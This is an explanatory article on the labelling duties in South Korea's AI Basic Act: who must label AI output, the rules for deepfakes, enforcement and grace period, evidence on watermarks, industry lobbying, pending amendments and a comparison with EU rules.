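# South Korea's AI Basic Act and its duty to label AI-generated content

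## What does the law require, and of whom?

The AI Basic Act is South Korea's general law on artificial intelligence (AI). It took effect on 22 January 2026 and applies one set of rules across the whole economy, whereas many other countries regulate AI sector by sector. Much of the Act deals with support for the AI industry, and a smaller part puts duties on companies that offer AI. Under Article 31, which contains the duty most people will notice, a company must tell users when its product runs on generative AI and must label what the product makes. Some English versions call the law the "Framework Act". CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, uses that name but says "Basic Act" would be more literal.

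The National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024. The vote was 260 to one, with three abstentions, according to 이 (2026), in *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다*. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, traces the law to a government strategy of December 2019. A first merged bill lapsed in 2024 when that Assembly's term ended, and the next Assembly merged nineteen new bills into one. The chairman of the Legislation and Judiciary Committee said that the Assembly should pass this bill first and amend any incomplete parts later. The Act was promulgated on 21 January 2025, and the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) lists a further amendment on 20 January 2026, two days before the Act came into force.

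Anyone who has to design a label must read three layers of rules. The first is Article 31 of the Act, which has only four paragraphs and leaves the methods and exceptions to a presidential decree. The second is Article 23 of that decree, which is also binding. The third is the transparency guidelines of the Ministry of Science and ICT, which also drafted the decree and enforces the Act. The guidelines are not binding, but they contain most of the practical detail. Eichen, in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, calls them interpretive and expects them to evolve. Digital Policy Alert's *Guideline on Artificial Intelligence Transparency Obligations* records a version of 22 January 2026 and a revised one of 27 January.

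Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) paraphrases the definition of generative AI as AI that learns what its input data are like and imitates them to make new content, such as pictures or video. A watermark is a mark inside an image, video or sound recording. It can be a logo anyone can see or a pattern only software can find. Metadata is information a file carries alongside its content, such as the author's name. *콘텐츠 진위성에 관한 개요*, a guide from the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, presents watermarks and metadata as tools for checking who made a picture and whether AI altered it. The distinction that matters for the law is between a visible label, which people can perceive (a logo, a caption, a spoken notice), and a machine-readable mark, which normally only software can detect.

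### Developers, service operators and users

The Act places its duties on two kinds of "AI business operator", and one company can be both. An AI developer builds AI and provides it to others. The law firm Shin & Kim gives Naver, with its HyperCLOVA model, and OpenAI, with ChatGPT, as examples. An AI service operator offers a product or service built on a developer's AI, as the South Korean company Wrtn Technologies does with its writing service.

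People and firms that only receive an AI product or service are users, and users have no labelling duty. Under the ministry's guidelines, even a YouTuber who makes and publishes videos using Sora, OpenAI's video generator, is a user, however many people watch.

The ministry's guidelines on high-impact AI include an example with a longer chain, involving software that makes film actors look younger. The company that develops the underlying technology for recognising and altering faces is an AI developer. A second company, which adapts the technology for the film industry and sells a de-ageing service, is an AI service operator. Both must comply with the transparency duties. The film producer who buys the service and edits the altered scenes into a film is a user and does not have to comply. Neither does the streaming platform that shows the film or the subscriber who watches it. The law therefore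 guarantees a label to the producer, who already knows the face is artificial, but not to the audience.

It is less clear how much the model developer has to do. In the film example, the developer is among those who must comply. But in an announcement that Digital Today reported the day before the Act took effect, the ministry also said that the business that directly provides AI products and services is responsible, and Park's table of the ministry's rules assigns both notice and labelling to service operators alone. The two accounts are consistent for a company like OpenAI, which develops a model and also offers it directly to the public. They are harder to reconcile for a developer that only supplies other businesses, and a cautious one would probably build a labelling function into what it supplies.

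Article 4 extends the Act to conduct abroad that affects the South Korean market or users in South Korea. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, a foreign company without an office in the country must also appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of three thresholds: total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year, AI-service revenue of at least 10 billion won, or an average of one million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the year. The representative's listed tasks all concern large-scale and high-impact AI, so a foreign company that offers an image generator must label its output whether or not it needs a representative.

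### The three duties

Article 31 contains three separate duties. The first attaches to the product, the other two to what comes out of it.

| Duty | When it applies | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice, Article 31(1) | A product or service uses generative AI or high-impact AI | Tell users before use that the product or service runs on such AI, for example in the terms of use, on the screen, or on a sign where it offers the service offline |
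| Labelling of generative output, Article 31(2) | A company provides generative AI, or a product or service that uses it | Indicate that generative AI made the output, by a visible label, or by a machine-readable mark together with at least one notice in text or speech |
| Clear notice or labelling of deepfake output, Article 31(3) | An AI system produces sound, images or video that are hard to tell from reality | Notify or label in a way that users can clearly recognise, with a lighter rule for artistic and creative works |

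High-impact AI, which appears only in the first row, is AI that can significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in areas the Act lists, such as energy, medical devices, hiring, loan decisions and school assessment. The ministry reads the category narrowly, excluding systems in which a human intervenes in the final decision. It says few current uses qualify, apart from highly automated cars. In practice, the duty to give advance notice therefore currently applies mostly to generative AI.

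The second and third duties overlap, since a realistic AI-made video is also generative output. Park attributes this to a drafting error. The decree and the guidelines distinguish the two duties by setting different labeling methods for each. For ordinary output, the company can either put a logo on a picture or hide a watermark or metadata in the file. If it hides the mark, it must also tell the user at least once, in text or by voice, that AI made the output, because a person looking at the picture can't see the mark.

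For deepfake output, the guidelines accept only a label that people can perceive. "Deepfake" is broader here than in everyday speech, where it usually means a forged likeness of a real person. Article 31(3) covers any virtual sound, image or video that is difficult to distinguish from the real thing. It does not require that a real person appear or that anyone intend to deceive, so a photorealistic image of a street that does not exist would count. It does not cover text, so an invented news article falls under the second duty only, and a note in the file's metadata plus one notice would satisfy that duty.

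The decree also requires the company to consider the age and the physical and social circumstances of its main users. According to Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026), Article 23(3) of the decree requires that users be able to check the notice easily by sight or hearing, "or by using software". Read literally, the last phrase could allow a mark that a phone app reveals. The guidelines exclude machine-readable marks for deepfake output, but the decree is the binding text, and a company in a dispute might well rely on its wording.

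When deepfake output is an artistic or creative work, or part of one, the Act itself lets the company give the notice in a way that does not hinder the work's exhibition or enjoyment. Normally a realistic video must carry its label for as long as the AI-made footage runs. Under the exception, the company can show the notice at a different time from the main content, or use a non-visible method, so that a logo does not cover the scene. The exception is for AI business operators. A film-maker who is only a user does not need it, because users have no duty to label.

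### Inside the service and outside it

The guidelines also distinguish between output that stays within a service and output that leaves it. When people view output inside an app or on a website, the company may label either the output or the screen around it. A chatbot can open with a notice or keep a logo in the chat window. Where space is short, an explanation can appear when the pointer rests on a button. A voice assistant can play a notice before use, or an appliance can carry the information on its casing, and neither has to repeat it with every answer. A document-drafting tool that shows a logo and gives notice before use does not have to label each paragraph it writes.

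Once the output can leave, by download or by sharing, the surrounding screen no longer helps, and the output itself must carry the mark even if the company has already labelled the screen. The form depends on the file:

- A text file can carry the mark in the header or in the metadata, and program code can carry it in a comment or the project description.
- An image can have a logo, or an invisible watermark or metadata.
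- A video can have a logo in part of the frame, a notice at the start, or an invisible mark. Deepfake video needs the visible label for the whole of the AI-generated footage.
- A sound recording can open with a short spoken statement, which need not continue or recur, or it can carry an inaudible watermark.

Suppose a small company offers an app that makes short videos using another company's model. The company is a service operator and must tell users, before they use the app, that it runs on generative AI. A line in the terms of use or on the opening screen is enough. A user asks for two clips, a cartoon of a talking cat and a photorealistic scene of a flood in central Seoul. While the clips play inside the app, a clear label on the playback screen meets the labeling duty for both.

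Suppose a user downloads two AI-generated clips from a company's app, a cartoon and a realistic flood scene. The cartoon is generative output that nobody would take for reality, so the company can embed an invisible watermark and show a single message at download stating that AI made the clip. The ministry has named animated webtoons (online comics) as an example of content that can be labeled this way. The flood scene is deepfake output, so it needs a label that viewers can see, such as a logo that stays in the frame throughout. If the scene were part of a creative work, the company could move the notice out of the picture, for instance to a card before the film begins. The app has to distinguish these cases for every clip its users request, and the company bears the risk of misclassifying one.

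Finally, the user posts both clips on a social network. The Act does not require the user to label them or mention AI. It also sets no penalty for cropping the logo out of the flood scene before posting. A bill now before the Assembly would address that gap.

Games make it hard to separate AI output shown inside a service from output taken outside it. Disclosure is easy for a character that talks to the player through generative AI, since the company can put "AI" in the character's name or disclose it in the first exchange of dialogue. The company must also announce AI-generated voices when play begins, for example at login. Similar rules for conversation services cover a virtual pop artist who chats with fans. But players also share screenshots and recorded clips, which may contain AI-made scenery or characters. The guidelines' rule for exported output applies where a service provides a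 function for taking AI output outside, and a "share clip" button looks very much like such a function.

Jung Ho-sun, a lawyer at the firm Hwawoo, argued the opposite at a seminar for game companies in August 2026, according to *AI로 만든 게임 스샷도 워터마크 표시하나요?* (문, 2026). Jung said a game image blends so many separate elements that a perfect real-time watermark is close to technically impossible. Jung also argued that screenshots and recordings merely document play, and that a duty to mark the whole file would go further than the law's purpose requires. Jung advised companies to give a general notice, on the loading screen or in the terms of use, that AI made some backgrounds and characters, and to keep internal logs of where they used it. This is a law firm's advice, not the ministry's position. The argument seems persuasive for a frame with an AI-made tree in the background, but much less so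 for a clip that is mainly a lifelike AI character speaking.

### Exemptions

The final text of the decree lifts all or part of the notice and labelling duties in two situations. The first is when the use of AI is obvious from the name of the product or service, text on the screen, the outside of a device, or the output itself. A service with a name like "AI Portrait Maker" could reasonably claim that it doesn't need to give advance notice. It is less clear whether the name would also excuse the service from marking a realistic portrait that leaves the service, since a stranger who later sees the portrait won't have seen the name.

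The other exemption covers AI that a company uses solely for its own internal business, such as a tool that summarises reports for its staff. The word "solely" matters because a great deal of AI-made material begins as internal work and ends up in front of customers. Jung's advice to game companies addressed this situation using the Act's definitions rather than the exemption. A studio that uses a commercial AI tool only in-house, to draw concept art or write quest text, is merely a user of the tool and may have no labelling duty, even though players will see the results. If the studio builds generative AI into the game, so that characters improvise their lines, it becomes a service operator and takes on all the duties.

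### Orders, fines and the grace period

The highest fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The ministry can fine a company directly under Article 43 for failing to give advance notice. For a missing label, it must first issue a corrective order under Article 40(3), and a fine follows only if the company does not comply. Shin & Kim divide the sanctions this way, and two other accounts are consistent with theirs. BKL, another law firm, names missing advance notice, failure to appoint a domestic representative and disobeying a corrective order as breaches with consequences. Venture Square's *The Basic AI Act* ties the fine of up to 30 million won to ignoring an order. None of the three lists a missing label as a ground for an immediate fine.

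The Act's requirements are strictest for deepfakes, yet an app that exports unlabelled deepfakes can be fined only if it disobeys an order to stop, provided its terms of use mention generative AI. If the terms don't mention it, the app can be fined immediately.

Either route normally starts with a fact-finding investigation, which the minister can open on learning of a suspected violation or receiving a report or complaint. The ministry has announced a grace period of at least one year from January 2026, during which it defers investigations, corrective orders and fines except in extreme cases, such as loss of life, human rights violations or damage on a national scale. Meanwhile, companies can take questions to a help desk, which keeps consultations confidential and accepts anonymous ones. The ministry has also promised to keep refining the guidelines.

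The duties still apply during the grace period, which only suspends enforcement. A company that exports an unlabelled deepfake today is breaking Article 31, but except in extreme cases it will not be fined before late January 2027.

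## Why require labels, and do they work?

The ministry was planning a watermark rule more than a year before the Act passed. Lee Jong-ho, then the science minister, announced it on 25 October 2023 as a way to limit the harm from deepfakes and fake news, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Introduce 'Watermark' on AI Creations*. In August 2024 Kim Nam-chul, a director general at the ministry, said the rule would go into the AI Basic Act. Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT to Promote Legislation on Generative AI Watermark* reports that Kim also acknowledged the rule's limits, noting that the messaging service Telegram has no servers in South Korea, so officials can do little there even when they know someone is breaking the law.

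The official case for labels has since expanded beyond deepfakes. Jeong Ju-yeon (2026), in *AI기본법 '표시의무', 현장은 무엇을 고민하는가*, a paper for the industry group Startup Alliance, gives the usual reasons: users have a right to know what they are looking at, labels protect them from being misled, and people will trust AI services more if companies are open about them. Jeong adds that the industry broadly accepts these aims and objects mainly to the design of the rules.

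Article 1 of the Act, in CSET's translation, names two purposes, which are to protect human rights and dignity and to strengthen national competitiveness. Labels are supposed to serve both by building trust, since people who can tell when AI is being used should be more willing to use it. When the Assembly passed the Act, the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) listed Article 31 among the measures for building trust, and said these measures were meant to prevent problems arising from AI's technical limits and its misuse.

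Officials don't claim that labels will do much on their own. One called watermarks "the minimum safeguard" against abuses such as deepfakes, TRT World reported in January 2026. It seems fair to judge the duty by that standard. Labels need not stop every deepfake, but they should help at least some of the people who would otherwise be fooled.

### Harms that a label does not prevent

A 2024 scandal revealed that Telegram users in South Korea were using AI to make sexually explicit material, mostly of underage girls. Seungmin Helen Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, counts the scandal among the social risks that form the background to the Act. The watermark plan was older, but the scandal showed how much damage a deepfake can do without deceiving anyone. Such an image humiliates the girl in it even if every viewer knows it is fake, so a visible watermark would do very little to protect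 her.

Criminal law deals with this harm more directly. Making sexually explicit deepfakes is punishable by prison as well as fines, and a 2024 law also made it a crime to view them. The AI Basic Act places no duties on the individuals who make or view this material. Seungmin Helen Lee illustrates the gap with xAI's model Grok, which in January 2026 could turn ordinary photographs into sexually explicit ones. The Act would require a watermark on the resulting images, but it would not protect the people in them.

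Election deepfakes are different because they do harm when people believe them. During the 2025 presidential campaign, AI-generated pictures showed the candidate Lee Jae Myung bowing to a statue of Mao Zedong and wearing a Chinese-flag face mask. Voters who knew the pictures were AI-generated would have had much less reason to care about them. Even so, the Assembly had already gone further than labels for elections. A 2024 amendment to the Public Official Election Act bans election-related deepfakes within 90 days of a vote, and a 2025 amendment to the law on information networks penalises intentionally spreading false information.

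The government still saw AI-made fake news as a threat to the local elections of June 2026. Prime Minister Kim Min-seok called ministers together 50 days before the vote, more than a month earlier than usual, because of that threat, according to a government press release of April 2026.

What remains for the label is mostly realistic material that no other law bans outright, and viewers who would take it for real. For the label to help such a viewer, four things have to go right:

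- The company behind the tool marks the output.
- The mark survives copying and uploading.
- The viewer notices it.
- The viewer draws the right conclusion from it.

### Do companies mark their output?

Most AI image generators did not label their output before they had to. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 widely used generators, from ChatGPT to small phone apps. They asked each one for at least two pictures, including a harmless one ("A PhD student") and an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then searched the files for hidden marks and the pictures for visible ones, and read the companies' documentation.

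Nineteen of the 50 generators (38%) put a machine-readable mark in at least some of their images. Only nine (18%) added a visible label, and five of those let the user remove it by ticking a box or paying for a subscription. The other four (8%) always put a visible label on deepfakes, which is roughly what South Korea now requires for realistic images exported from a service.

Company size made a large difference, but only for hidden marks. Eight of the ten companies that ran their own models used hidden marks, while two used visible labels. Most of the smaller apps built on other companies' models had neither, and a watermark that a developer used in its own product did not automatically carry over to apps that rented the model. All nine generators with visible labels labelled every picture, not just deepfakes. This is simpler than labelling only deepfakes, which requires software that can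 recognise a request for one.

These figures describe what companies did voluntarily, and compliance should be higher now that the duty is in force. It was low before partly because a company that marks its output while its rivals don't may lose customers. *AI Watermarking* (2026) cites a survey in which 30% of users said they would stop using ChatGPT if its output carried watermarks. This risk is probably the best argument for requiring labels by law. But a legal requirement only works if companies are able to comply. Seungmin Helen Lee reports a December 2025 survey of 101 South Korean AI startups in which 98% did not feel ready for the Act.

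### Does the mark survive?

On social media, platforms run the software that turns machine-readable marks into labels. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded the output of ten popular AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. All of it carried standard provenance marks, and the platforms labelled 61% of the uploads. They also commonly stripped the marks from the files, so someone who saves such a clip and posts it elsewhere may be posting an unmarked copy.

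An earlier test in 2026 by the publication Indicator, which the same paper summarises, found lower rates, with YouTube labelling about half of the uploads, TikTok a third and Instagram 14%. The two tests used different sets of tools, so the higher figure in the later one isn't good evidence that platforms have improved. YouTube's labelling matters a lot in South Korea, where more than half of people use it as their main source of news, according to a 2023 survey that Seungmin Helen Lee cites.

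Platforms labelled material already in circulation less often than these test uploads. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues also collected 10,722 posts using keywords related to AI and to sensitive subjects, and had experts examine 500 of them. Only 33% of the deepfakes they found carried a label from the platform, and the median deepfake had 160,000 views. The researchers were measuring platforms against European expectations, whereas South Korean law doesn't oblige platforms to label anything.

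The two studies together give a rough estimate for hidden marks. If 38% of generators mark their images and platforms label 61% of marked files, a picture from a randomly chosen generator has about a 23% chance of appearing with a label (0.38 × 0.61 ≈ 0.23). This estimate gives a tiny app the same weight as ChatGPT and uses marking rates from before the law. If every generator complied, the figure would rise only to 61% unless platforms also got better at reading marks.

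A visible logo doesn't depend on the platform because it is part of the picture, which is a good reason for South Korea's stricter rule on deepfakes. But Jeong points out that a screenshot, a crop or a re-edit can be enough to remove a logo, and that text loses its label as soon as someone pastes it elsewhere. Digital Today reports that instructions for removing watermarks circulate online, and neither forging a mark nor cropping one out is punished.

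### What do viewers make of it?

The evidence on whether people notice labels is thinner. One problem is placement. In 2025, the monitoring group AI Forensics found that Instagram's AI labels did not appear on the web version of the service. Jeong raises another problem, warning fatigue. If everything AI has touched carries a label, people may start to ignore the labels, even on the deepfakes that matter. Jeong presents this as a possibility, not a measured effect, but it is plausible because companies find it easiest to label everything.

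The evidence is better on how people respond to labels they have seen. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), researchers showed 1,601 Americans an AI-generated message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The message was about equally persuasive in all three groups. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that labels made people rate content as less accurate but had limited other effects.

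I wouldn't take these results as proof that labels fail against deepfakes. -->

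## What was disputed in the enforcement decree, and what may change?

Companies could not know what a lawful label looked like until the ministry wrote the enforcement decree. The ministry planned to publish a draft by the end of June 2025 but, according to Seungmin Helen Lee, released the first one on 8 September, less than five months before the Act took effect.

Draft guidelines followed on 17 September. On 12 November the Ministry of Science and ICT opened the formal 40-day notice period with a revised draft and took comments until 22 December, according to its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government agency continued to accept comments on its website until 21 January 2026, the day before the Act came into force. The final decree appeared that month.

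The rule on machine-readable marks changed most between September and November. The first draft let companies label ordinary AI output in a form readable by either people or machines. The November draft kept that choice but required at least one notice alongside a machine-readable mark, a condition that is now in the final decree. The November draft also exempted a company that had clearly labelled a deepfake from adding the separate label for ordinary generative output.

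The important change for deepfakes came in the guidelines. The September draft of the decree allowed a notice that users could check "using software". In its October 2025 comments, the Business Software Alliance (BSA) read the draft guidelines as accepting hidden metadata in the C2PA format, an industry standard for recording where a file came from. The ministry ruled out hidden marks for deepfakes in the final guidelines but left the wording about software in the decree, so the two texts still do not match.

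### Who should do the labelling?

CCIA (2025), an American trade group for technology companies, asked the ministry to rewrite the decree's transparency article to bind only service operators, not developers. The service operator decides where the AI appears and what the user sees, and it often retrains the model or builds it into its own software. A developer, especially one abroad, may not know what its customers have done with the model. CCIA thought it unfair to hold that developer responsible for labels.

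In October, BSA, whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and OpenAI, believed the drafts had already settled this point, because the guidelines gave the duty to whichever business finally provides the product to users. By December it had gone further, asking in its second set of comments that the deepfake duty apply only when someone makes the output public, and that it fall on whoever posts or distributes it. BSA argued that the person who publishes a video knows its content and context, while the company behind the tool can only guess whether viewers will think it is real and is likely to label too much.

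This argument has some merit. A realistic flood scene that is harmless in a film-maker's folder becomes dangerous on a news feed, and the app's developer can't know where it will end up. But the proposal would have relieved BSA's own members of the duty and moved it from companies that the ministry can find to a great many users whom it mostly can't. A decree could hardly have made that change anyway, since the Act doesn't cover users.

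A lawyer quoted in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) said it would be more efficient to give the labeling duty to model developers, who have the technical means to embed an invisible watermark, than to the companies that use their models. The gap between developers and small apps in the test of 50 image generators supports this.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they suit different kinds of mark. CCIA's argument is strongest for visible labels, which depend on the screen and the setting, and the lawyer's is strongest for hidden marks, which are easiest to add where the picture is made. The decree treats the two kinds as alternatives for the same company, so it can't assign visible labels to one company and hidden marks to another.

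### Is a hidden mark enough?

BSA asked the ministry in December to restore the September wording. It said a hidden mark had been an alternative to a visible label, and that requiring an extra notice as well added a second duty and contradicted draft guidelines that encouraged C2PA. It also found "at least once" unclear for services that produce output continuously or in conversation. A voice assistant, for example, might have to give the notice once per answer, per session or per customer. BSA expected companies to redesign their screens for little proven benefit, and users to tire of warnings about harmless material.

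The ministry kept the condition, but under the final guidelines one notice before use is enough for voice assistants. A notice is needed because only software can detect a hidden mark, and the upload tests showed that software often fails to pass the information on.

The weakness of the compromise is that the notice reaches only the person who asked for the output, while anyone else who sees the output later gets only the hidden mark. BSA's complaint about the burden seems overstated for simple downloads, where adding the message takes the company very little effort, but its complaint about the benefit is harder to answer.

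BSA also wanted the decree to require labels only as far as technically feasible, taking account of cost and the state of the art. BSA took this wording from Article 50 of the EU AI Act. Such a clause would help companies whose file formats can't hold a durable mark, but any company could also use it to justify doing less.

### How much editing makes a picture AI-generated?

In both sets of comments, BSA asked for an exemption for small edits that don't change the content's meaning, such as adjusting brightness, cropping, converting a file and removing background noise. BSA said, for example, that a label should not be required when a photographer uses AI to blur a car's number plate or a journalist uses it to caption a recorded press conference. European law already has such an exemption, and BSA warned that without one South Korea would be stricter than the EU.

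This is probably the industry's best argument. Viewers who saw a label on the press conference would learn that AI was used on a recording in which every word is genuine, and some would trust it less for no good reason. The final decree has no such exemption, but the November draft let the ministry add exceptions by notice, which is quicker than amending the Act.

### Delay the fines, or the duties?

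Companies were asking for more time well before there was a draft decree. At a National Assembly hearing in February 2025, industry speakers called for a grace period of two to three years, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*. At least one lawmaker proposed delaying the Act until January 2029. CCIA requested a shorter delay in enforcement, of at least six months and preferably a year, because companies would have only weeks to absorb a final decree and some 400 pages of guidelines.

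The ministry offered a grace period for fines and told companies that this would have much the same effect as suspending the rules. BSA disagreed and asked for Articles 31 to 36 themselves to be suspended. It pointed out that while a duty is in force, a company must comply, and officials can demand documents, inspect its offices and issue corrective orders even if they never fine it. An inspection can expose confidential information and damage a company's reputation. For a company the size of Microsoft, these risks are surely more worrying than a fine of 30 million won.

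BSA got part of what it wanted. The duties took effect on schedule, but the grace period, as finalized, mostly spares companies investigations and orders as well as fines. BSA had also asked that officials get a court's permission before an inspection, and that a complaint alone not be enough to start an investigation, but under the final rules a complaint can still start one.

Seungmin Helen Lee proposes phasing in enforcement, with higher penalties, instead of extending the grace period past January 2027. She points out that the grace period removes the consequences of breaking the law, and that even without it, the maximum fine would mean little to most medium-sized and large companies.

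### Start-ups and civil society

Small South Korean companies complained that they could not tell what the law required of them, a more basic problem than those the international trade groups raised. The Act applies to a five-person start-up as it does to Naver, but the start-up has no compliance department to interpret it. This helps explain why almost none of the start-ups surveyed in December 2025 felt ready. When the Act took effect, start-ups also argued that the labelling rules went too far and could slow innovation, according to PetaPixel's *South Korea’s Landmark Laws Require Labels on AI-Generated Content*, which draws on reporting by The Guardian. Officials replied that 80 to 90% of the law promotes the industry. That may be true, but it does not make Article 31 easier for a start-up to follow.

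In *통합적 접근의 명암*, a report for the American think tank ITIF, Sejin Kim and Hodan Omaar (2025) doubted that the labelling rules would achieve much. They grouped the rules with other duties that, in their view, create paperwork without making companies more accountable. This seems a fair description of a line about AI in the terms of use, which hardly anyone reads. It fits a logo on a deepfake much less well, because the logo is meant to inform viewers.

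Civil society groups objected that the Act protects people too little and that companies face few consequences for ignoring the rules. Human rights lawyers noted that it does nothing for people whom fraudsters impersonate with AI. South Korea's human rights commission warned that the unclear decree would probably create gaps and loopholes. Start-ups also object to the vagueness, which leads careful companies to label everything and gives careless ones an excuse to label nothing. But start-ups want clearer rules to reduce their duties, while the civil society groups want them to strengthen protection for people harmed by AI.

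### The first year

Companies ask about labelling more than any other part of the Act. By September 2026 the ministry's help desk had received 461 online enquiries, of which 212 (46%) concerned the transparency duties and 117 concerned high-impact AI, 조 reports. These enquiries are not evidence of breaches, and a new duty that affects so many products was bound to raise questions. But companies were still asking eight months after the ministry had published detailed guidelines, so the guidelines have evidently not settled everything.

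Companies complained, as BSA had in 2025, that an invisible watermark is of little practical use to them if they must also give a separate notice. Part of the confusion arises because a company that reads only the Act will miss this extra condition.

Amendments that took effect on 21 July 2026 dealt with matters other than labelling, including public bodies' use of AI products and support for people who are vulnerable in dealing with AI, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026). Changes to labelling would have to come from new bills. Members of the Assembly introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August, by the count in 안's *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (2026), and two of them concern labels.

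### The Kim and Ahn bills

On 8 July, Kim Woo-young of the governing Democratic Party and sixteen colleagues introduced a bill that would create the editing exemption the industry wanted. A company would not have to label output when the AI only assists with standard editing, or when it does not substantially change the user's data or the data's meaning. The wording closely follows the European exemption that BSA had quoted. Kim said that transparency was necessary, but that a blanket duty covering simple touch-ups did not fit the way creative people work (박, 2026, *"생성형AI 표시 의무 일부 완화"...김우영 의원, AI기본법 개정안 발의*).

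The examples of simple editing that accompany the bill include colour correction, which is an easy case, but also generating a background, which can change a picture's meaning. For example, a politician photographed in an office could be shown in front of a burning building without any change to the face. The bill joins its two conditions for exemption with "or", so meeting either one is enough. If background generation counts as standard editing, such a picture might therefore escape the label even though its meaning has changed. Joining the conditions with "and" would require a label for that picture and still exempt one in which the photographer had only blurred a number plate.

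The bill would also change the lighter rule for creative works. It would replace "artistic or creative" works with "cultural products", a category from an existing law on the cultural industries, and would require only the minimum notice that does not spoil the audience's enjoyment. Instead of judging whether a video is art, a company would check whether it falls into a legal category, which a lawyer can determine.

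Ahn Cheol-soo of the opposition People Power Party introduced the other bill on 26 July. Under it, AI developers would add the machine-readable mark, and service operators would add a label that users can recognise. Taken together, the arguments of CCIA and the lawyer support this division of work.

The small company whose app makes videos with another company's model must now arrange for any hidden watermark itself, or hope that the developer supplies one. Under Ahn's bill, the developer would have to supply it, and every app built on the model should then produce marked files. The app company would only have to add visible words or a logo, which it can do easily.

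Ahn's bill might still be stricter for the app company than the present rules. For a cartoon, a service operator can currently choose a hidden mark and a single notice. The operator would lose that option if the bill requires a recognisable label on all output and a message at download does not count as one. Cartoons would then carry logos, as deepfakes do. The bill was still before the Assembly's science and technology committee in late September.

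### Platforms and people who post

South Korean law does not clearly require platforms to keep a label on a file after a user uploads it, and neither bill would change that. Park Ji-yeon, who heads the technology and media group at the law firm BKL, raised this gap at a seminar on 16 November 2026. Park said the law should state who is responsible for what, because one company applies the label and another controls whether it survives. Park thought this called for a separate law rather than an amendment to the AI Basic Act (홍, 2026, *AI 생성물 표시, 유통 플랫폼 책임은 공백*).

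A new law may be hard to pass. Ten days earlier, the National AI Strategy Committee, which coordinates AI policy across the government, had adopted the principle of amending the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones. According to 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*, the government will pursue separate legislation for defence and security, which the Act does not cover. But amending the law on information networks could satisfy both Park's proposal and the committee's principle. A 2025 amendment to that law already addresses what large platforms should do about false information, so a duty to preserve labels would not be out of place there.

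The government's efforts to regulate people who post AI-made material have focused on advertising. In December 2025, several ministries announced a joint plan to prevent false and exaggerated AI-made advertisements, block them quickly and punish offenders more severely, according to a Shin & Kim bulletin. A separate bill would require people who post AI-made advertisements to label them. Unlike the AI Basic Act, it would bind users. A seller who promotes diet pills with an AI-made doctor would have to disclose that the doctor is artificial, but someone who posts a fake flood video to frighten the neighbours would still not have to label it, because it isn't an advertisement.

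### The ministry's own reform

The ministry began preparing its own changes in late March 2026, two months after the Act took effect. It set up a study group of about 50 people in three sections, for legal scholars, industry and civil society. Since September a smaller working group has been turning the discussions into draft articles, and is also looking at the main points of the bills in the Assembly. An official at the agency that runs the process told 이 that if opinions on an article are sharply divided, the group may write two or more versions and leave the choice open.

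By mid-November the study group had met 49 times and the ministry had a draft, which it planned to discuss at a public hearing in December. The draft's main change concerns whom the law binds and in what role. CCIA, BSA and Ahn have each tried to answer that question for labels, so a new division of duties between developers and service operators seems quite possible. The draft's focus gives less reason to expect a duty on platforms, unless the ministry counts them among those the Act binds.

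The grace period could end in late January 2027, only weeks after the hearing, and the Assembly would still have to pass any change to the Act. Unless the ministry extends the grace period, it may start enforcing the current labelling rules while asking the Assembly to replace them. A company that builds its labelling system now might have to rebuild it within a year or two.

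## How do the European and Chinese rules differ?

China's labelling duties took effect on 1 September 2025, and the European Union's began to apply on 2 August 2026, while the South Korean ministry is still redrafting its rules. Both markets are much larger than South Korea's, and South Korean companies that sell in them must follow the local rules whatever the Assembly decides.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

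The EU AI Act divides labeling duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for purely personal purposes. A company that offers an image generator is a provider, and an advertising agency that uses it to make a campaign is a deployer. In South Korea, the agency would be a user and would have no duty to label.

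In the EU, providers must design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. They must also put a machine-readable mark in the synthetic images, video, sound and text their systems produce. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), providers must ensure that anyone who encounters the content can use a tool that detects the mark and reports the result in plain terms. The Korean decree requires only the mark and a notice.

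Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. *Transparency as Architecture* (2026), written before the guidelines appeared, objected that the Act defines none of these criteria in operational terms. The guidelines now explain each one. For example, a robust mark must withstand both common alterations and deliberate attacks. But the guidelines set no numerical thresholds, such as the share of marks that must survive compression, and the EU was still drafting common technical standards in December 2026.

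Deployers have a separate duty to tell people that a deepfake is artificial. They must also label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as a summary of a town council's decision. A deployer can't rely on the provider's hidden mark, because viewers should not need software to learn that a video is fake. A provider can add a logo to help its customers, but it must still add the machine-readable mark.

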